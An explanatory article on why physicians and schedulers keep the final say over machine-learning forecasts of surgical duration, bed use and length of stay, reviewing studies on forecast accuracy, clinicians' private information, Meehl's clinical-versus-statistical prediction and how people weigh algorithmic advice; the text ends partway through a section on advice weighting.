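# Why physicians keep the final say over AI forecasts in clinical planning

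## What the AI forecasts and what the physician decides

Clinical planning means deciding in advance how a hospital will use its time, beds, staff and treatments. For example, a hospital must decide how many minutes of operating-room time to schedule for a hernia repair, when to expect the patient to go home, and how many intensive-care beds to hold for that week's surgical patients. Hospitals have usually relied on a surgeon's judgment or averages of past cases. Some now also have a forecast from an AI, typically a machine-learning model, which is a program that uses thousands of old records to identify which facts about a case are associated with a long or short operation.

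The AI's forecast estimates what will happen, and the plan is what someone decides to do about it. A person usually has the final say, which is the authority to accept, change or reject the forecast when setting the plan. *Explainability in Human-AI Collaboration Under Information Asymmetry*, a 2026 paper in *Decision Analysis* on planning surgical durations, gives accountability, ethical concerns and information asymmetry as the reasons. Information asymmetry means that one party to a decision knows relevant things the other does not, and physicians often have contextual knowledge that the AI lacks. The paper gives these reasons in a single sentence of its abstract, as background to an experiment on explanations and trust. How much human authority they support depends on what the AI delivers and how much remains to be decided afterwards.

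### Where a duration forecast comes from

The AI normally forecasts the time from the patient's arrival in the operating room to their departure, which is much longer than the surgery itself. Rosenthal, Perron and colleagues (2026) report in *Development and Evaluation of an Operative Case Length Prediction Model* that the median patient at the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania spent 142 minutes in the room, while the median operation took 83. Their models use only facts the hospital knows at least a day ahead, such as the patient's age, body mass index and illnesses, the planned anaesthesia, the number of procedures and the surgeon's recent caseload.

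The most informative input is how long similar operations took before. To compute it, the program searches for at least five past cases with the same procedure codes, surgeon and hospital. If it finds too few, it tries the same surgeon at any hospital, then any surgeon at the same hospital, then the procedure codes alone. For about 22% of cases, none of these searches finds enough, and the program uses standard times that the hospital's staff have assigned to each procedure code.

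In *Comparison of Machine Learning Algorithms for Predicting Spine Surgery Duration*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied 3,376 spine operations in Busan, South Korea. The surgeon's identity was the most influential predictor in all four of their models, with 25 to 42% of the total influence, followed by the type of procedure and the surgeon's own estimate of the duration. Because this kind of forecast already uses the surgeon's estimate, comparing the AI with the surgeon partly means comparing that estimate with a corrected version of it.

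A hospital can forecast a procedure's duration at several points. *Machine Learning for the Prediction of Procedural Case Durations* (2023) covers forecasts made at scheduling, at the patient's arrival in the room, and at the first incision. A later forecast can draw on more facts, but less remains to plan by then. Waiting does not necessarily improve accuracy much. When Ko and colleagues added 43 variables known only after scheduling, such as the anaesthetist and the start time, their best model still explained 62% of the variation in duration.

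*Development, deployment, and implementation of a machine learning surgical case length prediction* (Zaribafzadeh, Webster and colleagues, 2023) describes how Duke University's hospitals predict the length of surgeries. A surgeon posts a case, sometimes months ahead, with its procedure codes and in some cases an estimate of how long it will take. The model runs at six the next morning, and by seven its prediction appears in the electronic health record, where a scheduler can use it to book the room. From August 2022 the surgical leadership directed schedulers to use the prediction, but they could still adjust it. They did, though by the end of the year the median gap between their numbers and the model's had shrunk by 7 minutes.

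At Duke, a scheduler sets the duration, and the surgeon influences it earlier through the codes and the estimate. Rosenthal and colleagues write that operating-room scheduling has no standard process, and that the numbers come from surgeons, their scheduling assistants or averages in the record system. "Physicians keep the final say" is therefore a simplification when applied to reserved minutes, though a fair one for the broader point that a human sets the plan.

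People use that authority to varying degrees. HealthDay's *EHR Scheduling Aids Operating Room Scheduling Accuracy* describes a 2024 pilot in which the share of predicted times that staff altered fell from 19.8% to 7.6%, and the share of accurately scheduled operations rose from 41.7% to 47.9%. The pilot compared one period with the one before it, so other changes at the hospital may have contributed.

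### From a forecast to a reservation

Suppose the forecast for an operation is a bell-shaped (normal) curve with a mean of 120 minutes and a standard deviation of 40. Reserving 120 minutes seems natural, but it is the best choice only if a minute too many costs exactly as much as a minute too few. Let a minute of overtime cost twice as much as a minute of idle time, and consider adding one more minute to the reservation. If the operation would have ended by then anyway, the extra minute is idle and costs 1. If not, it saves a minute of overtime, worth 2. Write $F(q)$ for the probability that the operation finishes within $q$ minutes. Adding minutes pays as long as $2(1-F(q))$ is larger than $F(q)$, that is, until $F(q)$ reaches two thirds. In general, with $c_o$ for the cost of an overtime minute and $c_i$ for the cost of an idle one, the best reservation $q^*$ satisfies

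$$F(q^*) = \frac{c_o}{c_o + c_i}$$

Two thirds corresponds to the 67th percentile, which on this curve is about 137 minutes, or 0.43 standard deviations above the mean. Operations researchers call this calculation the newsvendor problem, after the seller who must buy the day's papers before knowing how many customers will come.

The best plan changes with the costs, even when the forecast stays the same. If overtime and idle time cost the same, the best reservation is 120 minutes. It rises to 159 minutes if overtime is five times as expensive as idle time, and falls to 103 if idle time is twice as expensive as overtime. The shape of the curve also matters, because surgical durations tend to have a long right tail, meaning that a few operations run very late. A lognormal curve has such a tail, and with the same mean and standard deviation, its 67th percentile is about 131 minutes instead of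 137. A planner who is told only "two hours" can't calculate either figure.

Someone must set those costs, and financial records do not settle them. Zaribafzadeh and colleagues cite estimates of $22 to $133 for a minute of operating-room time, and for overtime they assumed two staff at $73 an hour each. Neither figure includes the burden on a patient who has fasted since the night before and then goes home because the morning's cases ran over. The calculation above also treats the operation in isolation. An overrun at nine in the morning delays every later patient in that room, while an overrun in the last case mostly adds overtime, so the right cost ratio differs from case to case.

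Judgments about which errors matter can also enter earlier, while engineers are training the model, where they are easier to miss. Training adjusts a model to minimize a penalty for its errors, called the loss function. Duke's health system required a model that would overpredict and underpredict the length of operations about equally often. An earlier version overpredicted by more than a fifth in 24.6% of cases and underpredicted by that much in 17.6%. It overpredicted particularly often on short outpatient operations, where reserving too much time could mean fewer operations and less revenue. The team changed the loss function until the two shares were 20.7% and 20.6%. A scheduler who accepts the model's forecast unchanged also accepts the health system's view of which errors matter.

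Better forecasts may achieve little if nobody changes the plan. Wang and Dexter (2022), in *More accurate, unbiased predictions of operating room times increase labor productivity*, simulated operating rooms and reduced the average forecast error while keeping the forecasts right on average, but productivity hardly changed. In their calculations, it rose by about 6% only when the hospital also booked cases into a longer period, for instance 11.5 hours instead of 10.5, while staff kept working 12-hour shifts. A manager has to make that scheduling change.

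People also find it hard to make decisions from uncertain forecasts. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) reports a test of a prototype with 16 healthcare professionals at a hospital. They struggled to turn the display of uncertainty into concrete planning decisions, even when they broadly understood it.

Beds raise the same problem. *Predictive analytics for cardio-thoracic surgery duration* (Nikolova-Simons, Keldermann and colleagues, 2023) lists the type of bed a patient needs after surgery and the length of the hospital stay, along with surgery duration, among the essential inputs to a surgical schedule. A forecast might give a patient a 70% chance of leaving by Friday. Whether to promise the bed to someone else depends on what happens to the second patient if the first one stays. A forecast of bed demand adds up such chances over many patients, but a manager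 still has to choose how many spare beds to staff. The physician who reads a forecast of length of stay may also decide when to discharge the patient and so help bring about the outcome, a complication that mostly doesn't arise with surgical duration.

### The AI as advisor, the physician as judge

The standard model of this division of labour in research on advice is the judge-advisor system, in which an advisor gives an estimate and a judge hears it and gives the final answer. *Human-AI Collaboration in Surgery Planning* (Fügener and Schiffels, 2021) applies the model to surgical durations, with the AI as advisor and the physician as judge. If the physician estimates 150 minutes and the AI forecasts 120, the physician may settle on either number, one in between or a different one entirely. Any answer that differs from the AI's is an override.

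In their design the judge predicts the duration, which is a narrower task than planning. In a real hospital the two are easy to confuse, because the booked time alone does not show whether the physician disagrees with the forecast. A physician who books 137 minutes after a forecast of 120 may know something about the patient that the AI does not, or may agree with the forecast completely and want protection against overtime.

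One reason for giving a human the final say, information asymmetry, concerns the forecast. A surgeon who knows of scar tissue that isn't in the AI's data may be able to estimate the length of an operation better. This reason no longer applies once the AI has the same fact, or if the scar tissue turns out not to affect the duration. Accountability and ethics concern mainly the plan, where someone decides how much each person's waiting counts and answers for the result. Both would still apply if the AI knew everything the surgeon knows. But they require a responsible human, who need not be a physician, whereas information asymmetry is a reason to give the final say to whoever has the knowledge.

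### How accurate the forecasts are

Physicians' final say needs defending because surgeons do not, on average, forecast the length of operations much better than the AI does. In *Optimizing surgical efficiency*, Kwong, Noorchenarboo and colleagues (2025) studied 17,246 elective general-surgery procedures at three academic hospitals. Their best model, a neural network, had a mean absolute error of 31.8 minutes, meaning that its forecasts were too long or too short by that much on average. *Can AI Predict How Long a Surgery Will Take*, their 2025 web page about the study, puts the surgeons' error at 35.3 minutes. Surgeons and the network differed far more in bias, the average error when overestimates and underestimates cancel out. Surgeons underestimated by 18.5 minutes on average and the network by 0.4.

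The journal abstract conflates these measures when it concludes that the network was more accurate "by more than 18 min". The typical miss shrank by 3.5 minutes, or 10%. Two of the other methods, linear regression and a random forest (an average over many decision trees), had errors of about 37 minutes, slightly worse than the surgeons'. The web page also reports that the surgeons' estimates and the network's explain the same share of the variation in duration, 0.78. Surgeons seem to have known quite well which operations would take longer but underestimated durations overall, perhaps in part because a short estimate can suit them. Adding 18 or 19 minutes to each of their estimates would remove the bias without any machine learning, and might well close much of the remaining gap.

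The advantage was larger in the Busan spine study, where the best model's mean absolute error was about 20 minutes below that of the surgeons' estimates, though those estimates were among its inputs. At the University of Pennsylvania, the model's error was 39.6 minutes, against 51.8 for the forecast built into the record system, which is easier to beat than a surgeon's estimate. The Pennsylvania model came within half an hour of the true duration in 59% of cases with a usable history, but in only 35% of those without one. Consistent with this, *Dive into the difficulties of predicting case durations when “doubletons” are included* (Paone, 2026) reports that the anaesthesiologists Franklin Dexter, Brenda Fahy and Richard Epstein judge machine learning suitable for common procedures at outpatient surgery centres, while methods that use the surgeon's or scheduler's estimate often perform well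 for uncommon ones.

Duke's figures bear most directly on the final say, because the schedulers there could see the model's forecast. Over 33,815 operations between August and December 2022, the model's forecast was within 20% of the true duration 5.9 percentage points more often than the schedulers' final figure, though they could have matched the model by copying it. The schedulers were within that range 3.4 points more often than earlier that year, but Zaribafzadeh and colleagues caution that more careful procedure coding may explain some of the gain.

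Most of these models are fairly small programs, and they use records from 2010 to 2024, so we can't infer much from their errors about the limits of AI forecasting. *PREBA* (2026) instead obtains duration forecasts from large language models, the kind of AI used in chatbots, without fine-tuning them for the task.

An older randomized trial, *Effect of a predictive model on planned surgical duration accuracy* (Strömblad, Baxter-King and colleagues, 2021), tested what happens when a hospital acts on the forecasts. It included 683 patients who had colorectal or gynaecological surgery at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center between April and June 2018. Each patient was randomly assigned a planned duration from either the usual process or a machine-learning model, with assignment balanced across surgeons and campuses. Planned durations differed from the actual durations by an average of 49.5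 minutes with the model and 59.3 minutes in the control group. The next patients waited an average of 16.3 minutes past their planned start with the model, compared with 49.4 minutes in the control group, and surgeons waited no longer between cases.

According to the trial's registry entry, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Improving Planned Surgical Case Duration Accuracy by Leveraging the EHR*, the scheduling office assigned each case a room and a start time. In the usual-process group, the office checked whether the default duration looked far too short or far too long. In the other group, the model calculated a new duration at 3 a.m. on the day before surgery. The trial therefore compared the model with a lightly checked default, which is a weaker test than comparing it with the estimate of a surgeon who has thought about the particular patient.

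A letter to the journal objected that simply adjusting for the schedulers' bias could achieve the same result as machine learning, and Strömblad and Wilson (2021) replied in *Simply adjusting for schedulers' bias in estimated case durations*. The trial's results give the objection some support. Waiting fell by 33 minutes per patient while the average error fell by only 10 minutes, roughly what one would expect if much of the benefit came from no longer booking too little time for operations. Wang and Dexter point out that correcting such a bias requires only arithmetic.

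## What physicians know that the AI does not, and whether it helps

The contextual knowledge mentioned in *Explainability in Human-AI Collaboration Under Information Asymmetry* justifies giving physicians authority over a forecast only if it improves the forecast. Private information is anything predictive that the physician knows and the AI does not use, while shared information is the data both can use.

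### Why the AI lacks a fact

Physicians can learn facts that never reach the record. Blood thinners make severe bleeding more likely, and an emergency physician can ask whether a patient takes them. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, point out that the electronic record may not mention the drug, for instance if the patient belongs to an underserved group and has had little contact with the health system. A ward physician may also know whether a frail man's daughter can take him in on Friday, which probably isn't recorded in any database field.

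Other facts reach the record too late for a model to use. Wei, Gay and colleagues (2025), in *Concurrent prediction of in-hospital mortality and length of stay*, built models that forecast how much longer patients in four Oxford teaching hospitals would stay. The inputs included diagnosis codes, which the hospitals record only at discharge, although the treating physician probably knows the diagnosis much earlier. The researchers used the codes anyway, arguing that staff could record the same information in real time. Until staff do so, a model running on the wards would lack this input and may be a little less accurate than the published results suggest.

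A fact can also be in the record in a form that the AI does not use. A surgeon planning a second abdominal operation can read in the report of the first that scar tissue had glued loops of bowel together, and cutting through it takes time. A model that uses only coded fields, such as age and procedure code, has no access to that information. The Oxford team derived 1,152 variables from the electronic record but used no free text or radiology images. These gaps are easier to close than the others because language models can now read operation reports. They therefore reflect the limits of a particular hospital's software more than the limits of AI.

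Finally, physicians know what they intend to do. A surgeon may plan to let a trainee perform the main part of an operation, which usually makes it longer. *A Quality of Mercy Is Not Trained* (Bhardwaj and Faraj, 2025) studied the development of a scheduling AI at a Canadian hospital, where surgeons sometimes booked an operation under a code that would get them the equipment they wanted but that had a shorter average duration. The surgeon knows which operation she will perform, while the model has only the code. Intentions are unusual because the physician can make her own forecast come true. When she expects to discharge a patient tomorrow, for example, she is partly predicting her own decision.

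A model can also learn some of what hospital staff know. A clerk at the Canadian hospital told the researchers that one surgeon always books two and a half hours for operations that take at least an hour longer. A model trained on that surgeon's actual operating times would predict the extra time too. But the records don't show which specialties leave preparation or anaesthesia out of the durations they report. The hospital's specialties differed in this, which added noise to the training data.

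In both examples, a clerk or a manager had the knowledge, not necessarily a physician. The clerks also knew which surgeons overbook and which finish early. Yet clerks and nurses had no part in designing the AI, and one surgeon said the clerks "just fill the slots". If private information justifies having the final say, some of that authority at this hospital would go to the clerks.

Some of what the clerks knew concerned the plan more than the forecast. The AI gave priority to patients whose surgery the hospital had previously cancelled, but it counted only cancellations on the day of surgery. One man had chartered a plane to get there and, according to a clerk, still didn't qualify for priority. A more accurate forecast of how long his operation would take would not have helped him.

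### How much a missing fact can matter

Alur and colleagues write an outcome, such as the length of an operation, as

$$Y = f(X, U) + \varepsilon$$

where $X$ is the shared information, $U$ is what only the physician knows, and $f$ is some unknown function of the two. The last term, $\varepsilon$, is noise, meaning whatever nobody could have foreseen, such as an instrument that breaks halfway through. The AI has only $X$. To make its average squared error as small as possible, it should forecast the average duration of all operations with the same $X$, written $E[Y \mid X]$. Those operations will still differ from one another, partly because of $U$ and partly because of noise. If the noise is independent of everything else, the squared error of this best forecast splits into two parts:

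$$E\big[(Y - E[Y \mid X])^2\big] = E\big[\mathrm{Var}(f(X,U) \mid X)\big] + \mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon)$$

More training data or a better algorithm can reduce the AI's error to this level but no further. The AI gives two patients with the same $X$ the same forecast unless it receives a new input that differs between them.

Suppose the best forecast from $X$ has a typical error of 40 minutes, a variance of $40^2 = 1{,}600$, and the facts only the surgeon knows, $U$, contribute a typical error of 24 minutes, a variance of $24^2 = 576$. Someone who knew both $X$ and $U$ would be left with a variance of $1{,}600 - 576 = 1{,}024$, or a typical error of $\sqrt{1{,}024} = 32$ minutes. The error falls by 8 minutes rather than 24 because we subtract the variances, not the errors themselves. By the same arithmetic, facts that contribute 12 minutes would reduce the error only to about 38.

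The 40 minutes are a root mean squared error, which gives large misses extra weight. If the errors follow a bell curve, this corresponds to a mean absolute error of about 32 minutes, close to the 31.8 that Kwong and colleagues reported for their neural network. The 24 minutes are only an illustration. The true figure will depend on the type of surgery and on what information the hospital gives the AI, and it includes only the part of $U$ that $X$ can't predict. If the record shows three earlier abdominal operations, for example, the AI can predict some scar tissue, and the surgeon's private information is only how much more or less there is than is usual for such a patient.

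An average of 24 minutes also doesn't show how the surgeon's knowledge is spread across patients. She might know some small thing about every patient that typically shifts the duration by 24 minutes in either direction. Or she might know nothing useful about 24 patients out of 25, but know that the twenty-fifth will take two hours longer than the record suggests. The variance is almost the same in both cases ($0.04 \times 0.96 \times 120^2 \approx 553$), but in the first she should adjust nearly every forecast a little, and in the second she should add two hours to one forecast in 25 and leave the rest alone.

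### The broken leg

The clinical psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example of a rare and decisive fact in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. An equation gives a 90% probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but we then learn that he has just broken his leg. The equation has no term for broken legs, so no sensible person would stick to its prediction.

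The encyclopedia article *Paul Meehl* explains why a broken leg justifies ignoring an equation that predicts someone will go out. A broken leg is an objective fact that people can establish with high accuracy, and it is strongly associated with staying at home. Meehl thought mental-health professionals rarely have a fact this clear, so they can rarely if ever justify disregarding a valid statistical prediction.

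Surgeons may have such facts more often. For example, a surgeon may have agreed with the patient to remove the gallbladder during the same operation, which is an objective fact and will certainly add time. A surgeon's feeling that a case will be difficult may also be right, but it isn't objective and, as far as anyone has checked, isn't strongly associated with how long the operation takes.

The example also shows how general knowledge can substitute for data. Very few people in any dataset will have broken a leg on the day in question, so a conventional statistical model could hardly learn how a broken leg affects the forecast, even if someone recorded it. A person can work this out without data. A large language model that had been told about the leg presumably could too, in which case the human contributes only the fact.

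### Testing whether physicians add anything

Nobody records $U$, so we cannot directly check whether physicians use it. Comparing their accuracy with an algorithm's does not settle the question either, because physicians may know more than the algorithm but use that knowledge badly. *Auditing for Human Expertise* instead tests whether, among patients with the same $X$, physicians' decisions $\hat{Y}$ are related to the patients' later outcomes $Y$. If physicians know nothing useful beyond $X$, the two should be unrelated, so the null hypothesis is $Y \perp \hat{Y} \mid X$.

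To test whether physicians can distinguish between patients who look the same to the algorithm, the researchers pair up patients whose inputs are identical. For each pair, they toss a virtual coin, and on heads they swap the physicians' decisions about the two patients but leave the outcomes as they were. They then count the errors across all pairs and repeat the procedure many times with new coin tosses. Under the null hypothesis that physicians can't tell the paired patients apart, the real decisions are as likely to rank near the bottom for errors as near the top. If the real decisions have fewer errors than almost all the shuffled ones, the physicians must have told some of these patients apart. The p-value is the share of shuffled datasets with fewer errors than the real one.

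Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to the emergency departments of three hospitals with acute gastrointestinal bleeding between 2014 and 2018. An emergency physician had to decide whether to admit each patient. The researchers treated an admission as a prediction that the patient would have an adverse outcome, which they defined as urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, death within 30 days, or readmission within 30 days of being sent home. About 42% of the patients had one. The algorithm was the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a simple sum of points from 0 to 23 that doctors use to judge the risk of such bleeding. The researchers compared the physicians' decisions with rules that admit everyone above a certain score:

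| Who decides | Share admitted | Accuracy | Adverse outcomes admitted (sensitivity) | Others sent home (specificity) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.24 |
| Score above 0 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.99 | 0.19 |
| Score above 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.33 |
| Score above 2 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.97 | 0.43 |
| Score above 7 | 0.40 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.84 |

The physicians were right 55% of the time and the score's most accurate threshold 79% of the time. That gap overstates the score's advantage, because accuracy treats an unnecessary night in hospital the same as sending home a patient who then bleeds to death. The most accurate threshold would have sent home 27% of the patients who had an adverse outcome, while the physicians sent home about 1%. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, note that under guidelines, such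 rules should catch at least 99% of these patients. Among the thresholds in the table, only "above 0" does, and its accuracy is 53%, no better than the physicians'. A hospital willing to accept 98% could use "above 1" and send home noticeably more people who don't need a bed.

In the swap test, the researchers formed 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs. Swapping the decisions within each pair increased errors in 42 pairs and reduced them in 2. It made no difference in the other 956 because the physicians had made the same decision for both patients or both patients had the same outcome. If the physicians had known nothing beyond the inputs, increases and decreases should have been about equally common. A split of 42 to 2 is like getting 42 heads in 44 tosses of a fair coin, and the p-value was below 0.001. With only 100 pairs, the split was 5 to 1 and the p-value was 0.061, so a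 hospital would need many patients to run such a test on its own staff.

In each of the 42 pairs, the physicians admitted the patient who turned out to need it and sent the other home. Swapping those decisions would have produced one dangerous discharge and one unnecessary admission, so the result holds however one weighs the two kinds of error. In this respect, the test is fairer to physicians than the accuracy table.

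#### Knowing more and predicting worse

The surgical example shows how someone can know more than an algorithm and still predict less accurately. Suppose the surgeon knows both $X$ and $U$, but her estimates also vary by 30 minutes for irrelevant reasons such as her mood, the last case she did or how she rounds. Her squared error is then $1{,}024 + 900 = 1{,}924$, so her typical error is about 44 minutes, compared with 40 for the AI.

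Her estimate is still useful, even though she is less accurate than the AI. The difference between her estimate and the AI's forecast consists partly of $U$ (variance 576) and partly of her own inconsistency (variance 900). The best combined forecast therefore moves $576/(576+900)$, or 39%, of the way from the AI's forecast to hers. Its typical error is about 37 minutes, lower than either achieves alone. Using only the AI's forecast would raise that error by 3 minutes, and using only hers would raise it by another 4.

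Physicians may also simplify. In another example from *Auditing for Human Expertise*, the expert considers only whether each factor raises or lowers the outcome, not by how much. A physician who sorts patients this way into "longer than usual" and "shorter than usual" loses much of the information in $X$, which an algorithm would use in full, but still conveys some information about $U$.

#### What the emergency-room result covers

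The swap test shows that physicians had information beyond the score's nine inputs: blood urea nitrogen, haemoglobin, systolic blood pressure, pulse, heart failure, liver disease, black stools, fainting and sex. No algorithm that uses only these nine could replace what the physicians added. But the electronic record contains far more than nine facts, and an algorithm with access to all of it might have separated many of the same pairs. The test can also count a more exact reading of one of the nine inputs as private information. For example, the score sorts haemoglobin into a few bands, so a physician who reads the exact value has more information than the score uses. Alur and colleagues got similar results when they defined the inputs in other ways, which suggests that the physicians were not merely reading the numbers more finely.

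The physicians' decisions may also have influenced the outcomes. An admitted patient can receive an urgent endoscopy that they would never have had at home, and the study would then count the admission as correct. The researchers argue that this is much less of a problem because a gastrointestinal specialist, not the admitting emergency physician, usually decides on the treatment, and because the data include readmissions of patients who went home. Some of the 42 pairs could still have come about this way, but it's unlikely that most did.

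A low p-value indicates that physicians have information the AI lacks, but it is a poor measure of how useful that information is. The 2024 paper tries to measure its usefulness in the same patients. The obvious approach, looking within groups of patients with identical inputs, is unreliable here because the 2,893 patients in the main sample fell into 669 such groups, most with only a handful of members, too few to tell whether the physicians were skilled or lucky.

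The researchers therefore formed seven larger groups, chosen so that small decision trees, with at most three levels of yes-or-no questions, could do little to sort the patients within a group any further. Within each group, they predicted the outcome from the physician's decision. In theory, this reduces the squared error by at least $4\,\mathrm{Cov}(Y,\hat{Y})^2$, apart from a small approximation error. A simple regression reduces the error by the squared covariance divided by the variance of the decisions, and a yes-or-no decision has a variance of at most one quarter.

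In practice, adding the physicians' decisions to the group averages improved the predictions only slightly. On 724 patients set aside for testing, the mean squared error fell from 0.1442 to 0.1362, an improvement of about 6% that was not statistically significant. Because the physicians admitted 86% of patients, their decisions conveyed little of what they knew about each one. In the highest-risk group they admitted everyone, so their decisions there added no information. A physician's estimate of the risk, on a scale from 0 to 100, might have contributed more.

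### Surgery durations and discharge dates

The most direct evidence on surgery is *Is Expert Input Valuable?* (Ibrahim and Kim, 2019), which used one hospital's data to compare three families of models for predicting how long surgeries take. One family used the physicians' forecasts, one used only data, and one combined the two. The combined models did best, so Ibrahim and Kim conclude that the physicians' forecasts contain valuable information that the data do not capture.

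A combined model may do better even if the physician has no extra facts about the patient. If the data-only models fell short of the best possible forecast from $X$, perhaps because the hospital had few past cases of a procedure, the physician's estimate could have helped by summarizing shared facts that the models used badly. The estimate would still be useful, but better modelling could eventually replace it. Something like this may explain the opinion, which Paone reports, that the surgeon's or scheduler's estimate often works well for uncommon procedures. A surgeon who has done an operation only twice may have no special facts about the third patient, yet understand the anatomy well enough to make a reasonable guess.

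Ibrahim and Kim also found that simple corrections to the physicians' forecasts performed comparably well. This fits the results of Kwong and colleagues, who found that surgeons erred mainly by underestimating. The finding only partly supports giving surgeons the final say, because the corrected forecast relies mainly on their judgment but someone or something else has to adjust it afterwards.

The 2025 Oxford study compares clinicians' predicted discharge dates with a machine-learning model's forecasts of length of stay. For planned admissions, the clinicians chose the right range of days 58.5% of the time and the model 56.6%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For emergency admissions, the model was right 44.2% of the time and the clinicians 40.2%.

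The clinicians predicted short stays better than the model did and long stays worse, a difference the averages don't show. Among emergency patients who left within two days, the clinicians were right for 70.0% and the model for 64.5%. For stays of three to six more days, the clinicians were right for 56.0% and the model for only 28.8%. But the clinicians recognized just 13.6% of the patients who would stay for one to two weeks and 2.2% of those who would stay longer, while the model recognized more than a third of each group. The clinicians tended to be too optimistic, and in 54% of their emergency predictions they gave a date earlier than the day the patient left. Someone who usually predicts a short stay will be right about most short stays, so the clinicians' success with these patients is weaker evidence of skill than it looks.

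The clinicians may still have known something about the early discharges. More than a quarter of their predictions for emergency admissions, and nearly half of those for planned admissions, were for discharge the same day or the next. By then, the person making the prediction may well have been arranging the discharge.

Long stays are harder to reconcile with the idea that contextual knowledge makes physicians better forecasters. Discharge after a long emergency stay often depends on social care, such as a place in a nursing home. The model's performance fell as emergency stays went on, which Wei and colleagues attribute to poor data on the availability of social care. Clinicians still did far worse than the model on these stays, even though this is where knowing that a nursing home has no places should help most. Perhaps they predicted when the patient would be medically ready to leave and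 forgot about the wait that follows.

The comparison has weaknesses. Clinicians recorded predictions for fewer than 5% of admissions, mostly patients with longer stays than average, and the hospitals gave no formal guidance on how to make the predictions. The model also had the diagnosis codes from the end of the stay. The most important weakness for judging whether clinicians have private information is that Wei and colleagues didn't test the clinicians' predictions combined with the model's. A clinician who is too optimistic about everyone may still know which of two similar patients will leave first, and accuracy figures can't show whether clinicians have this knowledge.

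### Where extra knowledge has not helped

Meehl's 1954 book reviewed studies that compared clinicians' predictions with simple statistical ones, and the statistical predictions nearly always did at least as well. Later studies had similar results. Rufus Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quote Meehl's 1996 preface, which describes a meta-analysis by William Grove and colleagues, published in 2000. The meta-analysis covered 136 studies from many fields, and by Meehl's count no more than 5% favoured the clinicians. The statistical methods were about 10% more accurate on average, though in many studies the two were about equal.

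This literature seriously challenges the argument from private information, because the clinicians had met the patient and often had more information than the formula used. In the meta-analysis, they did worse relative to the formulas when the data included a clinical interview, the kind of source that an AI working from coded records lacks. An interview gives the clinician many vivid impressions that are hard to weigh. Meehl suspected that having more data than the formula, along with chance, explained some of the few studies in which clinicians won. Extra facts may therefore have helped sometimes, but far less often than clinicians believed.

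An older objection to statistical prediction was that it deals with groups, while clinicians deal with individuals. The psychologist Gordon Allport argued that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it does not follow that a particular delinquent has an 80% chance of reoffending, since he will either reoffend or he won't. Allport was right that someone who knew everything relevant about the delinquent could make a more certain prediction. But a clinician needs to know some of those relevant things to justify departing from the 80% figure, and the record of clinical prediction suggests that most clinicians have overestimated how many they knew.

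The findings may apply less strongly to operating times than to psychiatric prognosis. A surgeon learns how long every operation took and can use that to improve, whereas a psychologist who predicts that a patient will relapse may never find out whether the patient did. But surgeons still underestimate operating times despite years of this feedback.

A small study of surgeons reached a similar result. The American College of Surgeons' *Understanding the Value of a Physician's Intuition* (2023) describes how Jayson Marwaha, Gabriel Brat and colleagues texted surgeons in Boston just before they operated to ask whether the patient's risk of complications or death was below average, average or above average. They compared the answers for 216 patients with what happened over the next 30 days. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a patient who had a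 complication received a higher predicted risk than one who did not. A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect prediction scores 1. The surgeons' intuition scored 0.70, and a model based on the College's risk calculator scored 0.83. A model that combined the two also scored 0.83.

The surgeons therefore knew something, but apparently nothing that the calculator's inputs didn't already cover. Brat explains that intuition draws on a lot of information the calculator doesn't have, but without any explicit system for weighting it. The question may also have been too crude to capture that information. A surgeon who had noticed something specific and alarming could only answer "above average", as surgeons did for 40% of the patients. With 216 patients, mostly under the care of trauma and emergency surgeons, the study could easily have missed a small improvement. The calculator's inputs also include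 clinicians' assessments, such as the standard grade for how ill a patient is before anaesthesia, so the calculator was already using some of the physicians' judgment.

There is also contrary evidence on surgical duration. Duke Health's *Algorithm Improves Accuracy of Scheduling Surgeries* reports a 13% advantage for its algorithms over human schedulers. The schedulers did worse than a forecast they could have copied, so their other adjustments more than cancelled out the benefit of any private information they had. But they would have known a surgeon's private information only if the surgeon had shared it.

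*Diagnosing Physician Error* (2022), by the economist Sendhil Mullainathan and the physician Ziad Obermeyer, examines testing for heart attacks in emergency departments. They trained an algorithm to predict each patient's risk, then looked at cases where physicians had tested a patient with a low predicted risk or had not tested one with a high predicted risk. In either case, the physician could have known something the algorithm did not. A physician who sends a high-risk patient home untested, for example, may have seen something reassuring that the algorithm could not use. If so, such patients should have done well afterwards.

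Many patients whom the algorithm rated as high-risk and physicians left untested went on to have heart attacks or other serious events, and some died. Physicians also tested many patients whose risk was predictably low, and those patients gained nothing from it. To check whether hidden differences between patients explained this, Mullainathan and Obermeyer compared shifts whose staff tested more with shifts whose staff tested less. Which shift a patient arrives on is largely chance, so patients on the two kinds of shift should be alike, including in ways only a physician would notice. High-risk patients did better when they arrived on a shift with more testing, but low-risk patients did not.

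Mullainathan and Obermeyer suggest that physicians use too simple a model of risk and give too much weight to typical heart attack symptoms, such as chest pain. But patients report chest pain on arrival and a nurse records it, so the AI has this information too. A physician who departs from the forecast because of chest pain may well believe that she is using information the AI lacks.

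## How physicians combine their knowledge with an AI forecast

A surgeon who knows something the AI does not still has to turn that knowledge into a number of minutes. In judge-advisor experiments, researchers measure the influence of the advice by the weight on advice, $w$, which is how far the judge moves from their own first estimate towards the advisor's:

$$\text{final} = w \times \text{AI} + (1-w) \times \text{own estimate}$$

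A surgeon who ignores the AI has $w = 0$, and one who adopts its forecast has $w = 1$. If she first estimates 150 minutes, sees a forecast of 120 and settles on 140, she has moved a third of the way from her own estimate to the AI's, so $w$ is one third. According to Fügener and Schiffels's summary of earlier research, advice makes people more accurate overall, but they rely too much on their own estimates.

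### One weight for every case

Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, argue that people also tend to average their own prediction with the algorithm's at much the same weight every time, whether or not they have useful private information about the case. The researchers call this naive advice weighting.

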